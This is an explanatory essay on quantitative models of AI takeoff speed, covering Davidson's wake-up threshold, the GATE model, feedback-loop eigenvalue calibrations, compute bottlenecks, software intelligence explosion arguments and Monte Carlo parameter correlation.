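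Wake-up meets the definition of a common shock because one event changes several drivers directly, without feedback between them. But it changes their growth rates without causing a sudden jump in levels. Budgets and chip orders would accelerate first, followed by larger training runs and, only years later, much better chips.

### Capability without a jump

The only sharp break in Davidson's model is the jump in investment at wake-up. He assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and that developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing methods. His model therefore doesn't include the undiscovered algorithm that Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect.

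Davidson doesn't rule out a jump in reality. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he gives about a 6% chance to a leap of more than ten years' progress somewhere around human-level AI. He starts from the AI Impacts collection, in which about half the trends had such a leap. He divides by four because AI Impacts went looking for leaps, and by four again because general intelligence is broad and recent AI progress has been steady. He then doubles the resulting 3% or so after considering an argument by the AI researcher Nate Soares about how abruptly humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Each adjustment is a guess, so the 6% is little more than a rough sign that he finds a large leap unlikely.

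A breakthrough added to the model by hand could still set off wake-up. Davidson assumes going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many tenfold increases in operations as going from 20% to 100%. In the central scenario, AI can therefore do 1% of tasks at about 10³⁰ operations and 20% at 10³², with the wake-up threshold somewhere between. Now suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms ten times more efficient.

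If effective compute is already just below the threshold, the discovery pushes AI past 6% and every investment rate changes at once. The discovery then raises algorithmic efficiency directly, and raises chip spending and research staff by triggering wake-up. If effective compute is only 10²⁸, the same discovery improves the algorithms and brings wake-up forward, but investment continues at its old pace until then. The joint effect of a breakthrough therefore depends on how close effective compute already is to a threshold that Davidson set by judgement.

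The placement of that threshold has a limited effect on Davidson's headline result, the length of takeoff. He starts timing takeoff when AI could automate 20% of tasks, which is after wake-up. The length of takeoff therefore doesn't show when investment sped up.

### How much automation and wake-up each contribute

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives the length of takeoff with and without the speed-up from AI automation. Its short, medium and long scenarios assume that human-level AI is relatively easy, moderately hard and very hard to train, respectively.

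| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
| Medium timeline, aggressive inputs | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Medium timeline, conservative inputs | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

Davidson concludes that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, though the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 4.5 across these scenarios. His summary gives about 12 years, instead of 14, for the medium scenario without automation. With conservative inputs, takeoff lasts decades even when AI helps with research, so feedback between the drivers doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff.

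Takeoff without automation lasts longer in the short scenario than in the medium one, probably because of a shortage of chips. Takeoff ends only when the world can run enough copies of the AI to replace every cognitive worker. If human-level AI takes little compute to train, developers can build it before the world has enough chips to run that many copies, and people working without AI's help would take years to supply the rest.

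Investment accelerates in both columns, so these runs measure the effect of AI automation but not of wake-up. For a rough estimate of wake-up's effect, suppose it never happened, and software efficiency kept growing 25% a year, chip quality 21% and chip spending 12%, the middle of the recent range for semiconductor revenue. Effective compute would then grow 58% a year and take about 16 years to rise 10,000-fold, the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. In Davidson's simple calculation, which includes wake-up but leaves out automation, the same rise takes about eight years. On these assumptions, wake-up roughly halves the length of takeoff.

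Wake-up matters most early on. Davidson finds that automation's effect on chips and software is small compared with the effect of rising human investment until AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. For chip spending, the figure is about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both figures.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an online version of the model that lets readers change the inputs, and it includes a summary of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn values.

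### Can everyone wake up on the same day?

A single wake-up date is a simplification. Chip companies, AI laboratories, investors and governments have different information and different reasons to act, so they would probably change course at different times. Laboratories might double their training budgets years before governments paid for chip research. Investment might still grow as fast as Davidson expects on average over the whole period, but it would not all change pace at once. The model also has no way to reverse wake-up, whereas investors can lose confidence, as some briefly did when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

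Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky" and says he doesn't model investors' incentives. He also doesn't work out whether the money would come from AI companies' own revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations. The source affects the timing, because outside investors can act on a demonstration before deployment brings in revenue.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson bases the 22% figure for chip spending on a few loose comparisons. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, grew 14% a year over the decade to 2021 and 29% a year at the end of that decade. Most of the countries he looked at raised munitions output by 20 to 45% a year during the Second World War. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, output could grow 14 to 35% a year. Davidson picks a plausible range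 from each comparison and averages the midpoints. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%.

These comparisons all concern supply, because Davidson expects production to limit investment more than willingness to pay does. He wrote at the time that someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips "simply couldn't". Nvidia, the main seller, sold only about $10 billion of data-centre products in 2022, so spending $100 billion would have meant accepting chips poorly suited to AI.

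Staff are similarly scarce. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* warns that new researchers may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work, especially in chip design. Doubling the number of researchers also makes progress less than twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some steps can't run in parallel. If salaries double along with budgets, no extra research gets done. Davidson therefore tries to count people and chips rather than dollars, and leaves out the price rises that a surge in spending would cause.

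Actual spending has since grown much faster than his figures implied. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, about 35 times its 2022 rate, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). The market forecasts Davidson used implied a 15-fold rise in AI chip sales by 2030. Large technology companies' capital spending is also rising quickly, though it also pays for land, buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), put their combined plans 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025.

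These figures count against the idea that supply would hold growth in AI chip purchases to a few tens of per cent a year, though part of the increase in revenue reflects higher prices and better chips rather than more chips. They don't refute the 22%, which covers all chips. AI chips started as a small part of the industry and could grow quickly by taking factory capacity and customers from other chips. Davidson expected that growth to slow once AI chips made up most of the market.

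They also support a doubt Davidson raised about his own model. He worried that wake-up might cause a one-off jump in research spending, perhaps more than doubling it, whereas his model only made spending grow faster from its old level. A jump would shorten the long delay before chips improve. A 77% rise in one year looks more like a jump than modestly faster growth, but it is a rise in capital spending, and research budgets may not have risen with it.

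It is harder to say whether the world has woken up in Davidson's sense. Nobody measures the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, and he admits that his capability measures mostly can't be observed directly. Investors reacted earlier than he assumed if that share is still below 6%, or more strongly if it has passed 6%.

Davidson's account of these limits leaves out electricity. The model adds each year's new chips to the world's stock and treats them as usable. If a data centre has to wait for a power connection, the company has paid for chips it can't run, and spending will overstate the growth of compute. A modeller would have to track working chips separately from purchased ones, with power and buildings limiting how quickly purchased chips can be put to work.

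### GATE: investment without a switch

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investors respond to the returns they expect, so spending can change whenever expected returns change, without a threshold like Davidson's.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and investors expect it to run AI workers worth $11 billion. A new algorithm then doubles the number of workers the same chips can run. If each worker's output keeps its price, the data centre is now worth $22 billion, and investors will want to build many more. As the number of AI workers grows, the value of an extra one falls, and building stops when a new data centre is worth only what it costs. In Davidson's model, an algorithm that left AI at 4% of tasks wouldn't change the pace of investment, whereas investors who follow expected returns would start ordering chips as soon as they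 believed the result.

The joint movement of algorithms and compute then follows from the investors' reasoning, so the modeller doesn't have to assume it. The effect on investment can also be small or even negative, whereas Davidson's threshold can only raise investment. If customers wanted few additional AI workers, the price of those workers would collapse, and investors might meet all the demand with fewer chips than they had planned.

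This approach shifts the difficulty to modelling investors' expectations. People who disagree about how soon AI will automate most work will also disagree about what a data centre is worth, so a modeller has to decide whose view sets the level of spending. In a review that Epoch AI published, Greenblatt found GATE's parameters somewhat less intuitive to set than those of Davidson's model, though he thought some of this was unavoidable. He also found the results confusing, perhaps mostly because the parameters were so far from what he considers likely. Davidson's 6% threshold is crude, but readers can easily see what it does and try another number.

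To reproduce the spending of 2025 and 2026 in Davidson's model, a forecaster would lower the wake-up threshold or raise the growth rates that follow it. With GATE, the forecaster would instead ask what returns could justify investing $725 billion in a single year, and whether investors who expect such returns would invest even more.

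## Models built as networks of feedback loops

Davidson assumed that investments would rise together, and GATE derives their growth from investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues take another approach to AI, using network diagrams to estimate how strongly each driver responds to the others and work out whether a change in one dies away or builds on itself. They build on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which develops a general theory of economies in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

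Each arrow in these diagrams has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. For example, an elasticity of 0.5 from research staff to algorithmic improvements means that 1% more staff produce 0.5% more improvements a year. Every arrow represents a causal effect, whereas some arrows in Martin and Eth's graph show only that one fact is evidence about another.

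### From one loop to two

The simplest network has one loop and comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Researchers improve algorithms, and the efficiency they have already reached makes further improvements easier or harder to find. The self-elasticity measures this effect. If it is 0.5 and efficiency quadruples, researchers add twice as much efficiency each year as before, but to a base four times as large, so the growth rate halves.

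At a self-elasticity of one, the growth rate would stay constant. Above one, it would rise as efficiency rose, even with the same staff and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the self-elasticity is well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below one. If this were the only loop, percentage growth would slow after a breakthrough unless the laboratory added researchers.

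AI adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the core loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

self-elasticity + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on improvements) > 1

The left-hand side is the total elasticity. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and a 1% increase in capability raises the yearly flow of improvements by 0.2%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding a self-elasticity of 0.5 gives a total of 0.9, so growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.2 rose to 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

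Full automation of research is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the total feedback can stay below one even when machines do all the research. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### Two drivers and one eigenvalue

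More capable AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data. The extra chips can train better models, run more experiments or run more AI researchers. Because several quantities accumulate at once, one total elasticity is no longer enough, and the modeller needs a matrix of how each quantity affects the growth of every other.

Here is one with two drivers and invented values.

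| | Effect of 1% better algorithms | Effect of 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Yearly addition to compute | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Each driver's effect on its own growth is below one (0.8 for algorithms and 0.4 for compute), so neither could keep up its growth rate alone, but together they can. If algorithms improve by 3% and compute grows by 2%, the yearly improvement in algorithms rises by 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3%, and the yearly addition to compute rises by 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2%. Each yearly gain rises by the same percentage as its level, so both growth rates stay the same.

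The matrix has multiplied this mix of changes by exactly one. That multiplier is called an eigenvalue, and the drivers accelerate together when the largest, or dominant, eigenvalue is above one. If the 0.4 in the lower left rises to 0.5, because better algorithms now attract more investment in chips, the dominant eigenvalue rises to 1.04.

Two drivers accelerate when the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their gaps. A driver's gap is the amount by which its effect on itself falls short of one. The gaps are 0.2 for algorithms and 0.6 for compute, so their product is 0.12. The cross-effects multiply to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in the original matrix and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in the altered one, so the drivers accelerate only in the altered one.

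Growth may accelerate only slowly when the eigenvalue is just above one. At 1.04, with algorithms improving about 30% a year, the growth rate would take roughly half a century to double. The size of the eigenvalue and the drivers' current growth rates therefore matter as much as whether the eigenvalue has passed one.

The original matrix also shows how a one-off jump spreads. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and compute had been growing at steady continuous rates of 30% and 20% a year, until a discovery suddenly doubled algorithmic efficiency.

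| Years after the jump | Growth of algorithms | Growth of compute | Algorithms relative to old path | Compute relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 26.4% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 28.4% | 22.3% | 1.76 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 29.4% | 20.9% | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| Eventually | 30% | 20% | 1.61 | 1.38 |

The effect propagates to compute, which grows faster for some years rather than jumping, and ends up 38% above its old path. Algorithms keep only part of their lead, because further improvements are harder to find and the additional compute only partly offsets this. Neither driver grows faster in the long run. With an eigenvalue below one and no other inputs growing, even the gains over the old path would eventually disappear.

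A common shock would raise both drivers in year 0. Nobody can double the world's chips overnight, but a discovery could reduce the compute needed both to train models and to run them. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate drivers that each speed up research on the other. With the same invented matrix and growth rates, but inference efficiency in place of compute, a discovery that doubled both drivers would eventually leave training efficiency at 2.25 times its old path and inference efficiency at 1.72 times its old path. So the matrix can represent both a common shock and propagation, but the modeller has to specify which drivers the discovery affects directly.

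Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the loop through inference efficiency is currently weak. They cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People working on the same problem had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. If agents stop making progress that early, running more of them on the same chips adds little. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task.

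### The 2026 calibration

To estimate the core loop from real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange its condition:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

One way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort (staff and experimental compute) have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about one. This method works only while algorithmic progress is steady, so it would become unreliable during an acceleration.

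They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on a common scale. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal increase in algorithmic efficiency does the same. That assumption requires better algorithms to save the same factor of compute at every scale. For the product to exceed one, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

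Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. The loop's strength is therefore roughly 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59, well short of one.

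The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues admit. It is self-reported and covers engineers' tasks, which are only part of research. On the other hand, the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones.

Another of their formulas suggests that even 9% may be too high. It multiplies the value of making AI researchers better, relative to running more of them, by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Older studies imply that the relative value is 0.15 to 0.3. At the upper value, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower value, even the whole budget would fall just short. A gain of 9% would need a share of 30 to 60%. Laboratories don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think they probably still spend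 little on running AI compared with staff and experiments.

The choice of algorithmic growth rate matters even more. The same calculation appears below with other rates, while research effort still triples each year and the 9% stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point | Strength of the core loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.63 | 24% | 0.37 |
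| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process is tenfold a year, and at that rate the loop would already sustain itself. But that figure includes gains from better data and later stages of training, and the effort behind those may also have grown faster than threefold. Published estimates of algorithmic progress fall on both sides of the threshold, so the calibration is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for judging whether an acceleration has begun.

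The calibrated strength also allows a rough estimate of how a breakthrough today would affect later growth. The strength of 0.59 is the core loop's direct contribution divided by one minus the self-elasticity, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rearranged condition. If the self-elasticity is 0.5, the direct contribution is 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.29, and the total elasticity is about 0.79. If a discovery doubled algorithmic efficiency while other inputs stayed fixed, the later growth rate would be about 0.87 times its previous value, compared with 0.71 times without the core loop.

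With all other inputs fixed, the jump moves the laboratory forward along the path it was already on and keeps it the same number of months ahead permanently. Its proportional lead in efficiency still shrinks, because efficiency on that path grows by a smaller percentage each month. By the time efficiency on the old path has risen tenfold, a twofold lead has shrunk to about 1.55-fold. If the total elasticity were above one, the same head start would produce a growing proportional lead.

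### What the economic loops would have to add

The calibration leaves out two kinds of slower economic loop, which Cunningham and colleagues' full condition adds to the core loop. Higher output can pay for training compute and data, which improve the models directly, or for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

With the core loop at 0.59, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.41. If spending contributed only through training compute, each one-point gain on the capabilities index would have to raise spending on AI by about 6%. A somewhat smaller rise would be enough if some of the money also paid for data, experiments or AI researchers.

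Whether 6% is plausible depends on what "output" means. If it means GDP, current evidence is far from supporting it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

But output can also mean the budget of a single AI company. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a 6% rise per point would make the budget a little under three times as large. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so one company could plausibly meet the condition even though the world economy doesn't. Some of that revenue would have come anyway, as more people heard of the products. The calculation also works only while the company can buy more chips without driving up their price, which is harder when all its competitors are buying too.

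The condition doesn't account for the time the economic loops take. Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment in chips and data rises one-for-one with output, with no delay for building a data centre or connecting it to power. Adding a delay to their equations wouldn't prevent an eventual acceleration, but a forecaster who predicted acceleration from an eigenvalue above one could still get its date wrong by years.

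### Would research run short of compute?

Even inside the laboratory, the core loop could weaken if AI researchers multiplied faster than the chips they need for experiments. How much it weakens depends on how well research labour can replace experimental compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. Above one, more labour can largely make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing better experiments.

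The differences are enormous when labour grows a lot. Suppose a laboratory gets a thousand times more research labour but the same compute, and labour and compute initially matter equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

At any value below one, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion on fixed chips would then require a self-elasticity above one. This is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI.

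Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Firms behave this way when they can replace labour with compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

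But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models kept growing. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. Measured this way, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore support either very easy substitution or none, depending on what counts as an experiment.

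The data are also thin, with 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. An error in that ratio wouldn't matter much if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the near-zero one could be far off, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run.

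Researchers could also avoid the shortage if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but show that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is always good enough, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many trials, but it still faces a ceiling. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to keep raising that ceiling.

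### Accelerations that stop early or stay narrow

AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others, so the parts it helps least could become a bottleneck, as experiments could. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts. If a training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, a tenfold gain on that step makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Even an infinite gain would only double it. Each improvement matters less than the one before, because the improved step uses a shrinking share of the compute. The total elasticity could therefore fall from above one at the start of a spurt to far below one by the end.

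A step can also have its own limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of their potential performance, no breakthrough in that code can more than double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results with few resources, such as by measuring how fast a model runs. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which take a lot of resources to test. A month of very fast progress on code is therefore weak evidence that other parts of AI research are about to speed up.

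An acceleration could also last but stay confined to the narrow capabilities that AI research needs. Only these narrow capabilities feed back into algorithms, so the broad capabilities that raise economic output don't affect whether algorithmic progress accelerates.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from better algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.1, but each 1% improvement in algorithms weakens their effect on broad capabilities by 0.2%. The elasticity for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capabilities slowed.

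Cunningham and colleagues admit that the distinction between narrow and broad is too sharp. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so they might advance along with AI research and affect parts of the economy. A narrow system might also find a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would make AI better at almost everything.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

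A software intelligence explosion is a runaway improvement in AI on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argue that this could happen once AI can do all of AI research.

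In their view, the weak loop in the 2026 calibration isn't decisive, because it comes from a period when AI was helping human researchers. After full automation, algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour then grows in proportion to efficiency, and progress accelerates if the return to research is above one and compute for experiments isn't a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about one, so full automation would bring the loop to the threshold for acceleration even if the AI researchers became more numerous but no smarter.

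If experimental compute does matter, the return has to be higher. It would have to exceed two if the elasticity of substitution were exactly one and labour and compute were equally important. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate implies a return close to that threshold, while the threefold estimate implies one far below it.

This argument also contains a common shock. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, doubling efficiency immediately doubles the number of AI researchers, and if better training makes AI smarter, each researcher improves too. A discovery that reduced only the compute needed for training wouldn't have the same effect, because the laboratory couldn't run more copies of its existing models. The equations therefore rely on an assumption about how often one discovery reduces the compute needed for both training and running models.

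*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to counting AI researchers in this way. If enough copies could always make up for lower ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, which provides more AI labour for tasks AI can already do, from capability, which lets AI do new tasks. Until AI can do every research task, the tasks left to humans limit total research output, however many copies run. On this account, a jump in efficiency could have little effect at 90% automation and a very large one at 100%.

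In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how far and how fast software would improve after full automation. Their answer depends on the initial speed-up, the later returns to software research and the distance to the limits of efficient software. They also allow for diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel. The initial speed-up can make progress fast even when the feedback loop is fading.

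For example, suppose automation makes software progress ten times faster overnight, starting from a rate of threefold a year, and the total elasticity is only 0.8. The growth rate falls from then on, but it doesn't return to its old level until software is 100,000 times more efficient. That takes about four years, compared with more than ten at the old pace. If software could become at most a thousand times more efficient, it would reach that limit in about 16 months. Someone outside the laboratory might see little difference between this and an explosion, even though growth would be slowing throughout.

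So a total elasticity below one rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a sudden, very large gain. The example assumes a tenfold speed-up, but automating all the researchers might produce a much smaller one if experiments take as long as before and chips are scarce.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also include research outside software. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so this means only that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the model stops it. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of further tasks advances quickly enough. Their simulation and the 2026 calibration can both be right, because the simulation starts with software research fully automated and the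 calibration describes laboratories that haven't reached that point.

Trammell and Korinek, in a review of research on the macroeconomics of advanced AI, are more cautious about the effect of automating research alone. They find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

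Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is similarly more confident in the loops that involve physical production. Its *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates, which rest on qualitative arguments, suggest that the software loop is the least likely to keep going, although it is the fastest because it needs no new factories. A breakthrough in algorithms might therefore produce a burst of progress that fades within a year or two, followed by a more lasting acceleration once AI can help build chip factories.

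## How simulations draw uncertain parameters together

We can't calculate the chance that at least one of the three loops keeps going from Forethought's estimates of 50%, 65% and 80% alone. If the loops were independent, the chance would be 96.5%. If the software loop kept going only in futures where the other two also did, it could be as low as 80%. Forecasters who simulate takeoff face the same problem with dozens of uncertain parameters.

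Most AI takeoff models use Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives each unknown a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If takeoff lasts less than a year in 500 of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of that outcome is 5%, with a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. More runs reduce the sampling error, but they don't correct mistakes in the ranges or the equations.

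### Pairing the draws

The simplest method draws each value independently, so a high value for one driver doesn't make a high value for another more likely. To link two drivers, the forecaster can use rank correlation. Suppose the computer has drawn 10,000 growth rates for algorithms and 10,000 for compute. It then reorders one list so that high values mostly sit beside high values in the other. Only the pairing changes, so each driver keeps the same range. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* describes the procedure, which most risk-analysis programs now include.

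A copula describes more fully which ranks go together. It can represent two drivers that are nearly unrelated in ordinary futures but reach their extremes together, which a single correlation can't. Clemen and Reilly (1999) show how to build a copula from experts' judgements of correlation and check how errors in those judgements affect the result. This matters for takeoff because nobody has a record of past takeoffs from which to measure the correlations.

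Suppose algorithms and compute each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Their orders of magnitude add up to give effective compute. The correlation between them changes the forecast as follows.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance of exceeding the mean by 1.5 orders |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.32 | about 1 in a million |
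| 0 | 0.71 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% |

A gain of 1.5 orders of magnitude is about 32-fold. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.8 makes a surprise gain of that size more than three times as likely, and a 32-fold shortfall more likely by the same amount, without changing the average forecast.

### A breakthrough needs a date

Correlated draws widen this forecast, but they don't simulate an event. Each draw fixes both drivers' growth for the whole run.

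Two simulation runs can both end with effective compute a hundred times above the median forecast after ten years. In the first, algorithms and compute both grow faster than expected from the start, and the ratio of each to its forecast rises by 26% a year. In the second, both follow the median path until year six, when a discovery multiplies each by ten. By year five, effective compute is already ten times above the forecast in the first run but exactly on it in the second. Observing five years of growth on the median path would therefore be strong evidence against the first scenario but hardly any against the second.

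To include the second kind of future, a modeller has to add an event that can occur at random during a run. For example, a discovery with a 5% chance each year would occur within ten years in about 40% of runs. The modeller also has to specify which drivers the discovery changes directly.

A correlation is a poor substitute for modeling the discovery itself, even for a forecaster who only cares about the final year. Suppose the two drivers in the table are independent, except that in 2% of futures a discovery raises both by an order of magnitude. The resulting correlation is 0.07, and effective compute has about a 0.5% chance of ending up at least 2.5 orders of magnitude above its mean without the discovery. Two normal distributions with the same averages, spreads and correlation would give a chance of 0.06%, about eight times too low.

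### The Full Takeoff Model's 10,000 runs

Epoch AI coded the Full Takeoff Model and ran the simulations. For most unknowns, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, which gives a faster takeoff. Half the draws fall on each side of the best guess. He lists three correlations as the most important:

- A strong one links the growth of investment in different areas of AI. If spending on software research grows quickly, he expects spending on chip research to do so too.
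- A medium one links the compute needed to train human-level AI with the gap between that amount and the compute for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. If human-level AI needs an expensive kind of training, the weaker system may well manage without it.
- Another medium one links lower training requirements with faster growth in investment, because spending would start from a lower base.

None of these reasons involves a breakthrough. The first correlation might reflect a real common cause, such as a wave of investor enthusiasm, but it affects how fast investments grow, not when a discovery happens. Wake-up happens in any run that reaches the threshold, whether or not the draws are correlated.

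Correlation between parameters widens some forecasts but not others. In Davidson's model, higher training requirements delay human-level AI and make takeoff slower. A wider gap also makes takeoff slower, but for given training requirements it brings human-level AI forward, because useful systems arrive earlier and speed up research. Drawing high requirements together with a wide gap therefore widens the range of takeoff lengths, while their effects on the arrival date partly cancel.

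A check against the present also makes some parameters depend on each other. Davidson redraws the other parameters whenever a combination implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. If the training requirement is low, this rules out wide gaps, because they would imply that substantial automation was already possible. The check reduces the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

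Davidson thinks he overestimated the correlations, which would make extreme outcomes too common. He also notes that his method never draws a value outside his chosen ranges, which makes extreme outcomes less common.

The table compares the simulated time from 20% to 100% automation with his own forecast.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
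| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

After running the simulation, he uses his judgement to raise the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly to allow for a breakthrough that causes a sudden jump in capability. He also expects takeoff to be somewhat slower in general than in the simulation, because the model leaves out delays in developing and using AI.

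*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median takeoff of 3.6 years. The training requirement, an important input, makes a larger difference. When Davidson lowers its median from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the median takeoff falls to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moves from 2043 to 2033.

He also varied each parameter while holding the others fixed. Training requirements had the greatest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Investment growth isn't among his seven most important parameters, so the strongest of the three correlations links inputs that matter less individually. But testing one parameter at a time could understate the combined effect of these inputs, because he expects them to move together.

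### The AI Futures Model

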